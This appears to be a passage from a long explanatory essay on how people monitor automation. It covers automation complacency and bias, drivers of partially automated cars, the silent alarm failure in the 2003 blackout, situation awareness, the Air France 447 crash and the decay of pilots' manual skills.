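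The groups began at a similar level, but after about 20 minutes the people with a steady program were doing much worse. Over the experiment they caught roughly one in three of the faults that the program missed, while people with the changing program caught about four in five. For the last 20 minutes the researchers shut the program off. The people used to a steady program then improved but still didn't catch up.

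In a second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the gauges the participants' only task. Participants then detected failures very well, whether the program's reliability was steady or changing. They neglected the gauges only when they also had to attend to the joystick and the fuel tanks. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people have nothing else to do.

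In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey based their account of complacency on that competition for attention. Operators always have to give some attention to manual tasks, and they give what is left to an automatic system that seems to need no supervision. Each time they check the system and find nothing wrong, they have a reason to check less, and checking less does no harm as long as the system works. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

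### What a check is worth

Reduced checking can also be a sensible response to a reliable machine. Suppose a fault is present once in 10,000 checks and each check takes five seconds. Finding one fault then takes 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours of attention, even if the operator never overlooks one. That isn't worthwhile if the fault would take an hour to fix afterwards, but it is if the fault could kill someone, unless the same attention could do more good elsewhere. For example, if another display in the same room shows an equally serious fault once in 1,000 checks, five seconds spent checking that display are worth ten times as much.

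More generally, a check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that a fault is present, d the chance that the check reveals it, L the loss that finding it would prevent, and c the value of whatever else the operator could have done with the time. With p at 1 in 10,000 and d at 1, L must be more than 10,000 times c.

The operator seldom knows p. If p is 0.0001, the chance of seeing no faults in 2,000 checks is 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 82%, so most operators with that much experience will never have seen one. But even if faults were fifteen times as common, one operator in twenty would still have seen none. The average fault rate can also mislead, because machines tend to fail in unusual conditions. An operator who is right to check rarely on a quiet day may need to check more often in a storm.

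Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even an operator who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults. To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often a good operator would check, and then show that this one checked less often.

The gauge experiment only partly meets that standard. People whose steady program missed seven of every sixteen faults should have watched it more closely than people whose program missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the two groups, which suggests that participants had not adjusted their checking to the program's real reliability. But each group had only about six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The researchers had also told everyone to focus on the other two tasks,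 and the simulator corrected any missed fault after ten seconds, so participants lost little by ignoring the gauges.

Manzey and colleagues came closer to the standard in their experiments with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system. They worked out in advance which readings a student needed to open to verify each of the automatic aid's diagnoses. Over time, students opened fewer of the readings that were merely useful but still opened more than 90% of the necessary ones, which suggests efficient checking rather than complacency. The exception was the most complex faults, which students could verify only by also acting on the system. Students whose aid carried out repairs for them were more likely to skip that extra work.

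### Automation bias, and looking without seeing

In the first AutoCAMS experiment, the aid improved students' diagnoses at first, but after a long run of correct diagnoses it gave a wrong one. Eighteen of the 42 students who had an aid accepted the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had warned them to check. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

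Eleven of the 18 students who missed the error had opened every reading they needed to catch it, and those readings plainly contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

To test the idea, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation straight after the decision and asked the students what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice. Six of them had not checked all the relevant readings. Another four had opened them all but could not report them correctly, and three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. The last student reported all the contradictory readings correctly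 but gave no clear reason for following the aid.

Only that student shows automation bias without any lapse of attention. One person out of 88 is very little evidence for such bias, and the other ten could just as well count as inattentive. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, separates bias from complacency by the type of error the machine makes, with wrong advice triggering bias and missing advice revealing complacency. This is convenient for experiments, but the six students who had not checked everything also followed wrong advice. The AutoCAMS results better fit Parasuraman and Manzey's view that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

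Faulty automation can mislead experts too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator study by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. Pilots with an aid that identified the icing made better decisions than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse decisions when it was wrong, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid also recommended what to do.

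Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it can affect teams as well as individuals. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, however, half of the students had seen the aid fail once at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen a failure. The students who had seen the failure slowly regained trust in the aid as it gave correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Seeing a machine fail may have much more effect than being told that it can.

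The same experiment gives less support to the idea that operators check a little less after each success. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. But both groups had used the aid for at most two hours, and operators may use theirs for years.

### Drivers who look away and drivers who look

Many people now supervise automation in their own cars. A partially automated car steers and controls its speed, while the driver stays responsible and must be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies of such systems, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

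Drivers looked less at the road and mirrors and more at other things when the automation was on. The effect was medium-sized, about half a standard deviation. It did not differ significantly between roads and simulators, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that unpublished studies would overturn it.

The evidence that drivers also do other things, such as using a phone, is weaker. Vasta and Biondi report a small increase overall, but it comes mainly from three groups of drivers in simulators. In the seven groups on real roads, the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. Drivers may be more careful when a crash would be real. Published studies may also exaggerate the effect, because Vasta and Biondi found signs of publication bias in these results.

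Vasta and Biondi suggest that drivers become bored and look around to bring their mental workload back to a comfortable level. But they found no overall difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. Their explanation fits that result only if looking around restores the workload, which the combined data cannot show. Like the participants with the gauges, drivers may instead be giving less attention to something that appears to need less.

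The studies also disagree on whether attention falls further during a drive, as it would with a vigilance decrement. In three of them, drivers' reactions to a test signal slowed more quickly with the automation on, but in another, drivers using it became faster at reacting.

The risk from the extra glances depends on how long each one lasts. American guidelines on distraction, which Vasta and Biondi cite, treat single glances of more than two seconds as a warning sign. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 56 metres in two seconds. Ten half-second glances are much less risky than one five-second glance, though the total time is the same. An average over many studies doesn't distinguish between them.

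An obvious remedy is to make drivers keep their eyes on the road. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested how well this works. Drivers on a test track supervised a Volvo that steered itself behind another car. The automation worked almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the Volvo's path, and the Volvo did nothing to avoid it.

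Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits and told drivers that they were responsible for supervising it. Reminders had also kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with the object and had not understood in time that they needed to act.

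These drivers had a clear view of the object and their hands on the controls, but they looked and did not intervene. Some may have looked at the object without taking it in, like the AutoCAMS students. Others may have seen it and waited for the car to brake. An eye-tracking camera would give the same reading for both groups and for drivers about to swerve.

Drivers may have been more willing to wait on the test track because they knew they were in an experiment and perhaps assumed the researchers would keep them safe. Hitting a rubbish bag is also fairly harmless, and swerving to avoid one can be worse. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often drivers would crash on a public road, but it is better evidence that watching drivers' eyes and hands cannot establish whether they are ready to intervene.

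### The 2003 blackout and the silent alarm

If people are poor at monitoring, engineers can use alarms instead. The control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, relied on alarms on 14 August 2003, the day of the largest blackout in North American history. The blackout left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

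NERC, the North American grid reliability organisation, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that FirstEnergy's operators received no new alarms after 2:14 p.m. Their alarm software had stopped working, but they got no warning of this. IT World Canada reported that the server running the software failed at 2:41 and a backup took over automatically, then failed too at 2:54. The backup offered little protection because it had taken over the same stalled program.

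Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) blamed the company's failure to trim those trees as well as its operators' poor knowledge of the grid's condition. The operators did not know they had lost any of the lines. They were relying on old information and discounted telephone calls warning that conditions were getting worse, according to The Register's (2004) account of the report. At 3:42 the lights in FirstEnergy's building flickered. NERC found that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software.

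A vigilance decrement cannot explain the missing line alarms, because none appeared on the screen for anyone to overlook. The operators missed the problem because the system did not flag it, which is one form of automation bias. Whether they were also complacent depends on how often they should have checked the grid by other means. Before the first telephone call, a long record of working alarms may have justified few checks. But a caller's report of trouble greatly raises the chance that a fault is present, so checking the alarm system was then well worth the effort.

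The alarms' silent failure probably did more harm than having no alarms at all would have. Operators who know that their alarms are dead can read the displays themselves and take a worried caller seriously. NERC noted that FirstEnergy's operators, had they known, could also have warned neighbouring grid operators to watch the company's lines more closely. FirstEnergy's operators did none of this because they saw no alarms, just as they would have if the grid had been healthy.

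The silence was itself evidence that something was wrong, though, because a control room of that kind normally receives scores of routine alarms in 90 minutes. If alarms arrive at random, on average one every two minutes, the chance that any given gap between them lasts at least 20 minutes is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A timer that went off after 20 quiet minutes would therefore give a false warning about once a month. On 14 August it would have gone off at around 2:34, half an hour before the first of the three lines failed.

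Operators can therefore leave much of the monitoring to alarms if an independent device also warns them when the alarms stop working. In Ohio, the operators would have learned from such a warning only that they could no longer rely on their screens. They would still have had to find out, within half an hour, which lines were in service and how much power each was carrying.

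## Losing track of what the system is doing

An operator who notices that something is wrong still has to work out what it is. This is easier if they understood what the system was doing when the trouble began. Researchers call this understanding situation awareness. They disagree about how far it can explain accidents.

### Three levels of awareness

The American engineer Mica Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is happening now, level 2 is understanding what it means for the task, and level 3 is anticipating what will happen next. A plant controller might see that a tank is 80% full and rising (level 1), realise that its outlet valve has stuck (level 2), and expect it to overflow in ten minutes (level 3). A controller who reads the gauge correctly but thinks a colleague is filling the tank on purpose has reached level 1 but not level 2.

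People perform worse when they must take over a task that automation has been doing. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and poor awareness is a large part of it. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) distinguishes three positions. Someone driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic is in the loop, and someone asleep while a coffee machine follows its timer is out of it. A supervisor is "on the loop", which Barshi considers the difficult position. Someone supervising the coffee machine overnight would need to know its current state, which state should come next and what might stop it getting there.

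Researchers measure awareness by freezing a simulation and questioning the operator about it. They might ask a pilot for the aircraft's altitude, or a controller which two aircraft are about to come too close, and then compare the answers with the simulator's record. *Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT)*, which describes the best-known version, explains that people questioned afterwards forget details, reconstruct events and generalise too much. The freezes come at random times so that operators cannot prepare for them. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley tested the method in two studies and found that the freezes did not disturb people's performance.

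The method measures what operators can recall without their displays, but at work they can look at the displays again. In one simulation, experienced air traffic controllers reported a smaller share of the aircraft as traffic increased. They may have been losing track, or sensibly ignoring aircraft that could not conflict with any other. Asking operators what the data mean or what will happen next avoids some of this difficulty, because they cannot simply read the answer off a screen.

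### The charge of circularity

Sidney Dekker criticizes the concept in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015). He repeats a warning by John Flach, another critic, about circular explanations. For example, an investigator might say that complacency made an operator lose awareness when the only evidence of complacency is the lost awareness. Explaining an accident by lost awareness is also circular if the accident is the only evidence that awareness was lost.

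Dekker argues that "loss of situation awareness" describes only the difference between what the investigator knows now and what the operator knew then. In hindsight, investigators can always find such a difference, so they can find lost awareness in almost any accident. In 1996, 85% of the Australian transport safety bureau's reports referred to it. Dekker also describes a prosecutor who argued that an operator had lost situation awareness and was therefore criminally negligent in an accident that killed two people.

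Endsley argued in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that her critics had misread her model. The freezing method gives a better answer to the charge of circularity, because researchers can score awareness without looking at how well the person performed. A pilot may understand a fault but lack the skill to deal with it, or recover by luck without understanding it. If people with low awareness scores also turn out to recover more slowly, that finding is therefore not true by definition.

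*Broken components versus broken systems*, a direct response to Dekker, argues that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness. In the Ohio blackout, for instance, the people telephoning FirstEnergy's operators had some of the knowledge the operators needed. This view makes it harder to blame an individual, but someone still has to show which information was missing and what difference it made.

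Investigators cannot pause a real accident to question the crew. To avoid circular reasoning, they therefore have to identify the particular fact the crew did not know and support this with evidence other than the crash, such as the crew's words on the cockpit recorder.

### People who control and people who watch

Experiments can test more directly whether people understand a system better when they control it. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) had 18 people either track a moving target on a screen or watch an automatic system do it. Occasionally the system began to respond differently, much as if a joystick that had set a cursor's speed now set its acceleration, so that a small push sent the cursor further and further off. The people in control detected the changes faster and more accurately.

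People controlling the system might have detected changes better only because they could feel the difference through the stick. In an earlier experiment with 16 people, reported in *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens tried to separate the hand's contribution from the eye's by training people in one role and then switching them to the other. In the 1982 study, people who had learned by controlling were also better at detecting changes when they later only watched. They no longer had a stick to feel, so they must have learned something about how the system behaves. People who had learned by watching gained no advantage when they took control.

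This supports Bainbridge's suspicion that the first supervisors of an automated plant draw on experience that their successors will not have. However, the evidence concerns only faults that change how a system responds to its controls. A person working those controls is best placed to notice such a change, but would not have the same advantage in noticing a slow leak in another part of the plant.

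The advantage of manual control can also disappear when controlling takes up too much attention. Ephrath and Young (1981) found in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures* that people who controlled a single simple task noticed changes sooner than people who watched. But according to Bainbridge's summary of their findings, overall performance in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. A pilot who is busy keeping the wings level has less time to look at the engine gauges.

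In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris asked why supervisors do worse. Their participants made navigation decisions for a simulated car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to give advice. The experiment compared five levels of control:

1. The participant decided without help.
2. The system recommended an option and the participant decided.
3. The system chose and acted if the participant consented.
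4. The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The system decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. They took longer to decide after working with automation, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. Participants lost the most awareness under full automation, and less when they had kept some part in the decisions.

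Endsley and Kiris concluded that the loss most likely came from a shift from active to passive processing, in which participants took in the information without working on it. Inattention was an unlikely cause, because participants still knew the basic data (level 1 awareness) even though automation had weakened their grasp of what the data meant (level 2). A change in feedback was also unlikely, because the displays showed the same information whether the participant or the automation was deciding.

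The experiment did not observe how people were thinking, so that conclusion rests on ruling out the alternatives, but it is plausible. Someone who has to choose between two roads must compare their lengths and traffic, while someone who watches a program choose can read the same figures without comparing them. Bainbridge had raised a related worry that a display which makes everything obvious may teach the operator less about the plant, because people remember information better the more they have thought about its meaning.

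Four years later, Endsley and David Kaber published *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task with four parts: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. A person, a computer or both together could do each part. People had higher situation awareness and a lower workload when the computer selected the option. This is not what we would expect if passive processing always reduced understanding. Perhaps the lighter workload left people more time to study the situation.

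People recovered worst from failures when the automation had been carrying out actions for them, although this kind of help also improved normal performance the most. Loss of awareness is therefore only part of the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator may understand what is happening and still be slow to act because the automation has been carrying out the actions. Whether more automation generally makes recovery worse is disputed.

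### Faults that the controls conceal

In these experiments the machine worked properly until it failed. Real automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it, as the autopilot did before the China Airlines dive. An autopilot can similarly hide ice on the wings. The ice builds up slowly, adding drag that slows the aircraft and reducing the maximum lift the wings can produce.

In level flight, lift must equal weight. Lift is proportional to C × V², where V is the airspeed and C, the lift coefficient, rises as the wing meets the air at a steeper angle. Beyond a certain angle the wing stalls, meaning the airflow breaks away and lift falls. An aircraft that needs 40% of its maximum C at 200 knots would stall at 200 × √0.4, or about 126 knots.

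If ice cuts the maximum C by a third, the aircraft needs 60% of what remains, and its stalling speed rises to 200 × √0.6, or about 155 knots. The added drag also slows it to 160 knots. To hold altitude, the autopilot has raised the nose until the wing is at 94% of the maximum lift coefficient it can still reach. The altimeter shows the same height as before. A pilot who remembers the normal stalling speed may think the aircraft is flying 34 knots above it, when the margin is now only five knots.

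The autopilot also adjusts the trim, the setting that determines which way the aircraft tends to pitch when nobody is pushing or pulling the controls. The autopilot disconnects when it reaches a limit or a stall warning goes off, leaving the pilot with an aircraft that is slow, nearly stalled and trimmed nose-up. If one wing carries more ice than the other, the autopilot has been correcting for that too, and the aircraft may roll as soon as that correction stops. In January 1997, a Comair aircraft was slowing in icing conditions near Monroe, Michigan, with its autopilot on. When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled out of control and crashed, killing all 29 people on board.

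Pilots flying by hand can miss a developing problem, even though they should feel the growing need to pull back. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, 20 airline pilots encountered gradual icing and an engine failure in a simulator, each problem once by hand and once on autopilot. They noticed the icing slightly sooner by hand, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Detection of the engine failure did not differ significantly. Several pilots flying by hand noticed problems late, apparently because they had been correcting for them without realising it, much as an autopilot can mask a fault from its crew.

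When flying on autopilot, the pilots most often noticed the icing from the movement of the control column. The autopilot in that simulator moved the column as it worked, so pilots could see or feel how hard it was compensating. If the column had stayed still, the same corrections would have been harder to notice. How well operators can follow an automatic controller therefore depends partly on whether they can see or feel its corrections.

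Displays can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge warned that a screen ideal for normal running may conceal the start of something abnormal. For example, a screen might show a green square whenever a pump's temperature is between 60 and 90 degrees. The square is easy to read, but it looks the same at 89 degrees and rising as it did at 65. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Engineers usually consider gradual deterioration a good thing because it avoids a sudden stop, but it gives the operator little reason to look.

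### Losing track of the mode

An autopilot has several settings, called modes. In heading mode it holds a compass direction, and in navigation mode it follows a programmed route. In 1983, Korean Air Lines flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down. According to Barshi, this happened partly because the pilots probably did not realise that their Boeing 747 was still in heading mode. An aircraft in the wrong mode may show no fault, because the autopilot is working correctly for that mode.

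Pilots can also select the right number in the wrong mode. A presentation by SA Technologies, Endsley's company, lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 that was descending to land near Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet a minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses just under 900 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

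Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main task for human factors is to specify how the interface shows what automation is doing, whether or not the automation has failed. Crews need to know its state, its current target, what limits its ability to reach that target, and whether the aircraft is approaching a boundary. In the icing example, the altitude display shows that the autopilot is meeting its target but not that it will soon be unable to. Mumaw also wants crews to know whether the data are valid. Invalid data were the first problem on Air France flight 447.

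### Air France 447

Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders. The Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet when the captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02 UTC. The copilot in the right seat, who was flying, had 2,936 hours' experience, and the copilot in the left seat had 6,547. At about 02:08 they turned 12 degrees left, probably to avoid bad weather shown on the radar.

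At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls," and corrected a roll to the right while also pulling the nose up. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. Because the measured speeds disagreed, the flight computers changed from normal law, which prevents the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to alternate law, which lacks that protection. A stall warning sounded briefly twice.

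By 02:10:16 the other pilot had noticed the bad readings and said "we've lost the speeds". He began to read out failure messages from the central display, in no clear order. The nose had risen to 11 degrees and the aircraft was climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The other pilot noticed the climb and asked the pilot flying several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. At about 02:10:36 the left-hand speed display began working correctly again, showing 223 knots. By 02:10:49 the nose was down to a little above 6 degrees.

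Two seconds later the stall warning started again, and this time it lasted 54 seconds. The pilot flying needed to push the nose down, but he selected full thrust and pulled the nose up. About 15 seconds into the warning, all three speed displays were correct and showed 185 knots, but he kept pulling up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 02:11:37 the other pilot took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so.

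The captain returned at about 02:11:42. The aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, the height at which he had left it, but falling at 10,000 feet a minute. None of the three pilots mentioned a stall. At 02:14:28, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

### What the crew did not know, and why

Flight 447 is a poor example of pilots slowly losing track while an autopilot hides a fault, because the speed readings were first disturbed only about one second before the autopilot disconnected. Until then the copilots had been discussing the temperature, the turbulence and whether they could climb, and had warned the cabin crew of rough air. BEA notes that concentration is lower in cruise, where events move slowly, but regards the pilots' surprise as normal for any crew. Most of what the pilots failed to understand happened after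 they took over.

On the cockpit recording, both copilots said that something was wrong with the speeds, so they had perceived the original fault. They did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which is a failure at level 2. Fifty-one seconds after the long stall warning began, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced thrust to idle and then tried to extend the speedbrakes. His words and actions strongly suggest that he thought the aircraft was going too fast, although it was stalled.

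The crew also failed to anticipate what the climb would do, which belongs to level 3. A climbing aircraft exchanges speed for height. If thrust exactly balances drag, its speed v₂ after climbing a height h is given by

v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ is the initial speed and g the acceleration due to gravity. Starting at roughly 240 metres a second, a climb of 3,000 feet (about 915 metres) leaves around 200. Flight 447 lost more than this, because its thrust was at first lower than even level flight required. The thinner air at 38,000 feet also left less room between flying and stalling.

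The faulty airspeed readings alone cannot account for the climb. They explain why the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to fly by hand, but they were wrong for 61 seconds at most. A crew can keep an aircraft safe for that long without airspeed readings by holding a suitable nose angle and thrust. BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed in cruise and found that those crews had not performed the emergency manoeuvre either, yet their aircraft had not strayed far from their flight paths. The pilot flying was also still pulling the nose up after the readings had recovered.

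The warnings made a correct diagnosis much harder. The flight computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent but displayed no message about it. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of autothrust, on a list that kept changing. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have led the crew to think that going too fast was the main danger. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the long stall warning. BEA could not rule out that the pilots never identified the stall warning amid this noise.

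Mode confusion may also have contributed. The flight director, a pair of bars showing the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and came back several times. Four seconds before the long stall warning, the bars returned in a mode that commanded a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the change. The pilot flying seems to have roughly followed the bars, and the BEA thinks they may have made him doubt the stall warning. The other pilot could not easily see what his colleague was doing with his sidestick, the small control lever beside each seat.

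The stall warning became misleading once the aircraft had stalled deeply. The system rejects readings of the wing's angle to the air when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and without those readings it cannot give a warning. The warning came back when the pilot flying lowered the nose, because the readings became valid again, and it stopped when he raised the nose. At least twice, he seems to have responded to the returning warning by pulling up again. This design fault could mislead even an attentive pilot, though it affected this crew only after they had missed the approach to the stall.

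The captain is the clearest case of someone who had to intervene without knowing what was happening. He had taken no part in the previous 97 seconds, and his colleagues could tell him only that they had lost control and tried everything. He could not tell from the height and nose angle alone how the aircraft had got there. BEA says he would have had to question the copilots about the sequence of events, but the situation was too urgent for that. BEA also thinks it was probably already too late to recover the aircraft, so his lack of awareness may have made no difference to the outcome.

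The copilots had never had the chance to learn some of what they did not understand. Neither had trained in flight for unreliable airspeed or manual handling at high altitude. Their simulator exercises on stalling took place at about 10,000 feet, where the margins are wider, and they knew that the warning was coming. Their theoretical training had also linked buffet, a shaking of the aircraft, with flying too fast as well as with stalling. On the A330, it occurs only on the approach to a stall. A pilot who takes the shaking for a sign of excessive speed has noticed it but misunderstood it, and watching the instruments more closely during the cruise would not have taught him what it meant.

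## How unused skills fade and how some are never learned

Neither copilot on Air France 447 had ever trained to fly an A330 by hand at high altitude. A captain who flew by hand for twenty years and then relied on the autopilot for ten might do just as badly in the same situation because the skill had faded, but could probably regain it much faster than the copilots could learn it.

People can lose a learned skill when they don't use it, which psychologists call skill decay. Automation can also keep people from learning a skill at all, because a machine does the work they would have learned from. Eventually an organisation may lose the last people who could teach the skill, and then it can't simply send its operators on a course to learn it.

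These three losses need different evidence. To show decay, a researcher has to test the same people before and after a period without practice, ideally alongside others who kept practising. One poor score doesn't show decay, because the person may never have been any better. To show a failure to learn, the fairest method is to assign learners at random to work with or without the machine and then test all of them without it. To show whether teachers are disappearing, a researcher has to follow a workforce for years and record who can still do the task unaided, how many people they are training and when they will retire.

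### How quickly people forget

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then not used it. They measured the loss as an effect size,

d = (average score later − average score after training) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another. Immediately after training there was practically no loss (d = −0.01). After more than a year without use, d was −1.4. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person would by then do about as well as someone at the 8th percentile of a newly trained group.

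People lost less skill on physical tasks than on cognitive ones, and less on tasks that needed speed than on tasks that needed accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, another meta-analysis, also found more decay on more cognitively demanding tasks. It found more decay, too, on "closed-loop" tasks, which in this literature are tasks with a definite beginning and end, such as a pre-flight checklist. Steering counts as open-loop because the pilot keeps making corrections.

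This partly contradicts Bainbridge. She thought operators would lose their sense of how far and when to move a control, but they may keep that sense for longer than they remember which valve to close first. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found a similar pattern. They trained people to fly on instruments and tested them after four months without any flying. The trainees could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations.

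The −1.4 is a rough guide at best. The studies that tested people after a year probably covered different skills from those that tested them after a week, so the averages don't show how any one skill fades. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, notes that earlier reviews relied on a modest number of studies, mostly with short intervals.

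The people in these studies had also stopped doing the task altogether, whereas an operator who supervises automation still sees it done every day and may sometimes do it by hand. Watching might slow the loss of skill, though Kessel and Wickens found that people who had learned by watching a system gained no advantage when they took control of it.

### Airline pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. All were flying that aircraft for U.S. airlines, and they averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours. A second pilot sat beside each one and carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

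To test hand-flying, the researchers compared three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot and autothrottle flew a programmed route. At the next, the pilots flew by hand but followed the flight director's bars, with the autothrottle still on. At the lowest, they flew from the basic instruments alone. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

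While arriving at the airport, the pilots missed 1 of 48 assigned altitudes on autopilot and 5 of 48 at each of the two lower levels of automation. They missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds at the highest level, 11 at the middle level and 7 at the lowest. All of these differences could be due to chance. The pilots did even better on the approach to the runway, making three speed errors and no altitude errors when flying from basic instruments.

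The exception was the missed approach, in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. Speed errors rose from 2 of 32 with the flight director to 12 of 32 without it. (One sentence in the paper reverses these two conditions, probably by mistake.) Casner and colleagues describe hand-flying skills as largely intact, which is fair for an ordinary arrival and landing but less so for this busier manoeuvre.

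The pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the flight management computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one point on the route to the next. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon and fifteen could fly to one, so they remembered how to operate the equipment. But only one pilot navigated without error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to give up the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

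The researchers also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly turning off the system that would have warned the pilots about them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
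| Airspeed wrong on every display | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots almost always noticed the problem but did worse at understanding the fault and responding in time. When the airspeed reading was false, nearly all eventually identified the fault, but half set off the stall warning four or more times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. The skewed heading was the hardest fault to diagnose, according to the figures in Werfelman's (2015) article for the Flight Safety Foundation, *Use It or Lose It*, although Werfelman calls it the easiest.

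Decay may not explain all of these results. Every pilot said they had practised beacon navigation thoroughly in training, and none still did so. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group that had kept in practice, so some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings. The seven who at least sometimes practised such diagnosis in their airline's refresher training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

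Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing keep their cognitive skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them.

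This is plausible, and it would mean that supervising can be a form of practice. But inattentive pilots may make more errors whether or not their skills have faded. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8.

### Recent practice and precise flying

Two other studies looked at whether pilots who had flown more recently were better at flying by hand. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) reported that airline pilots' manual handling in a simulator was related to their recent flying experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, measured how far pilots strayed from the radio beams that mark the path to a runway. The sample was 126 randomly selected pilots, according to Gan and Gan (2026) in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted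 accuracy better than total flying hours or the time since flight school.

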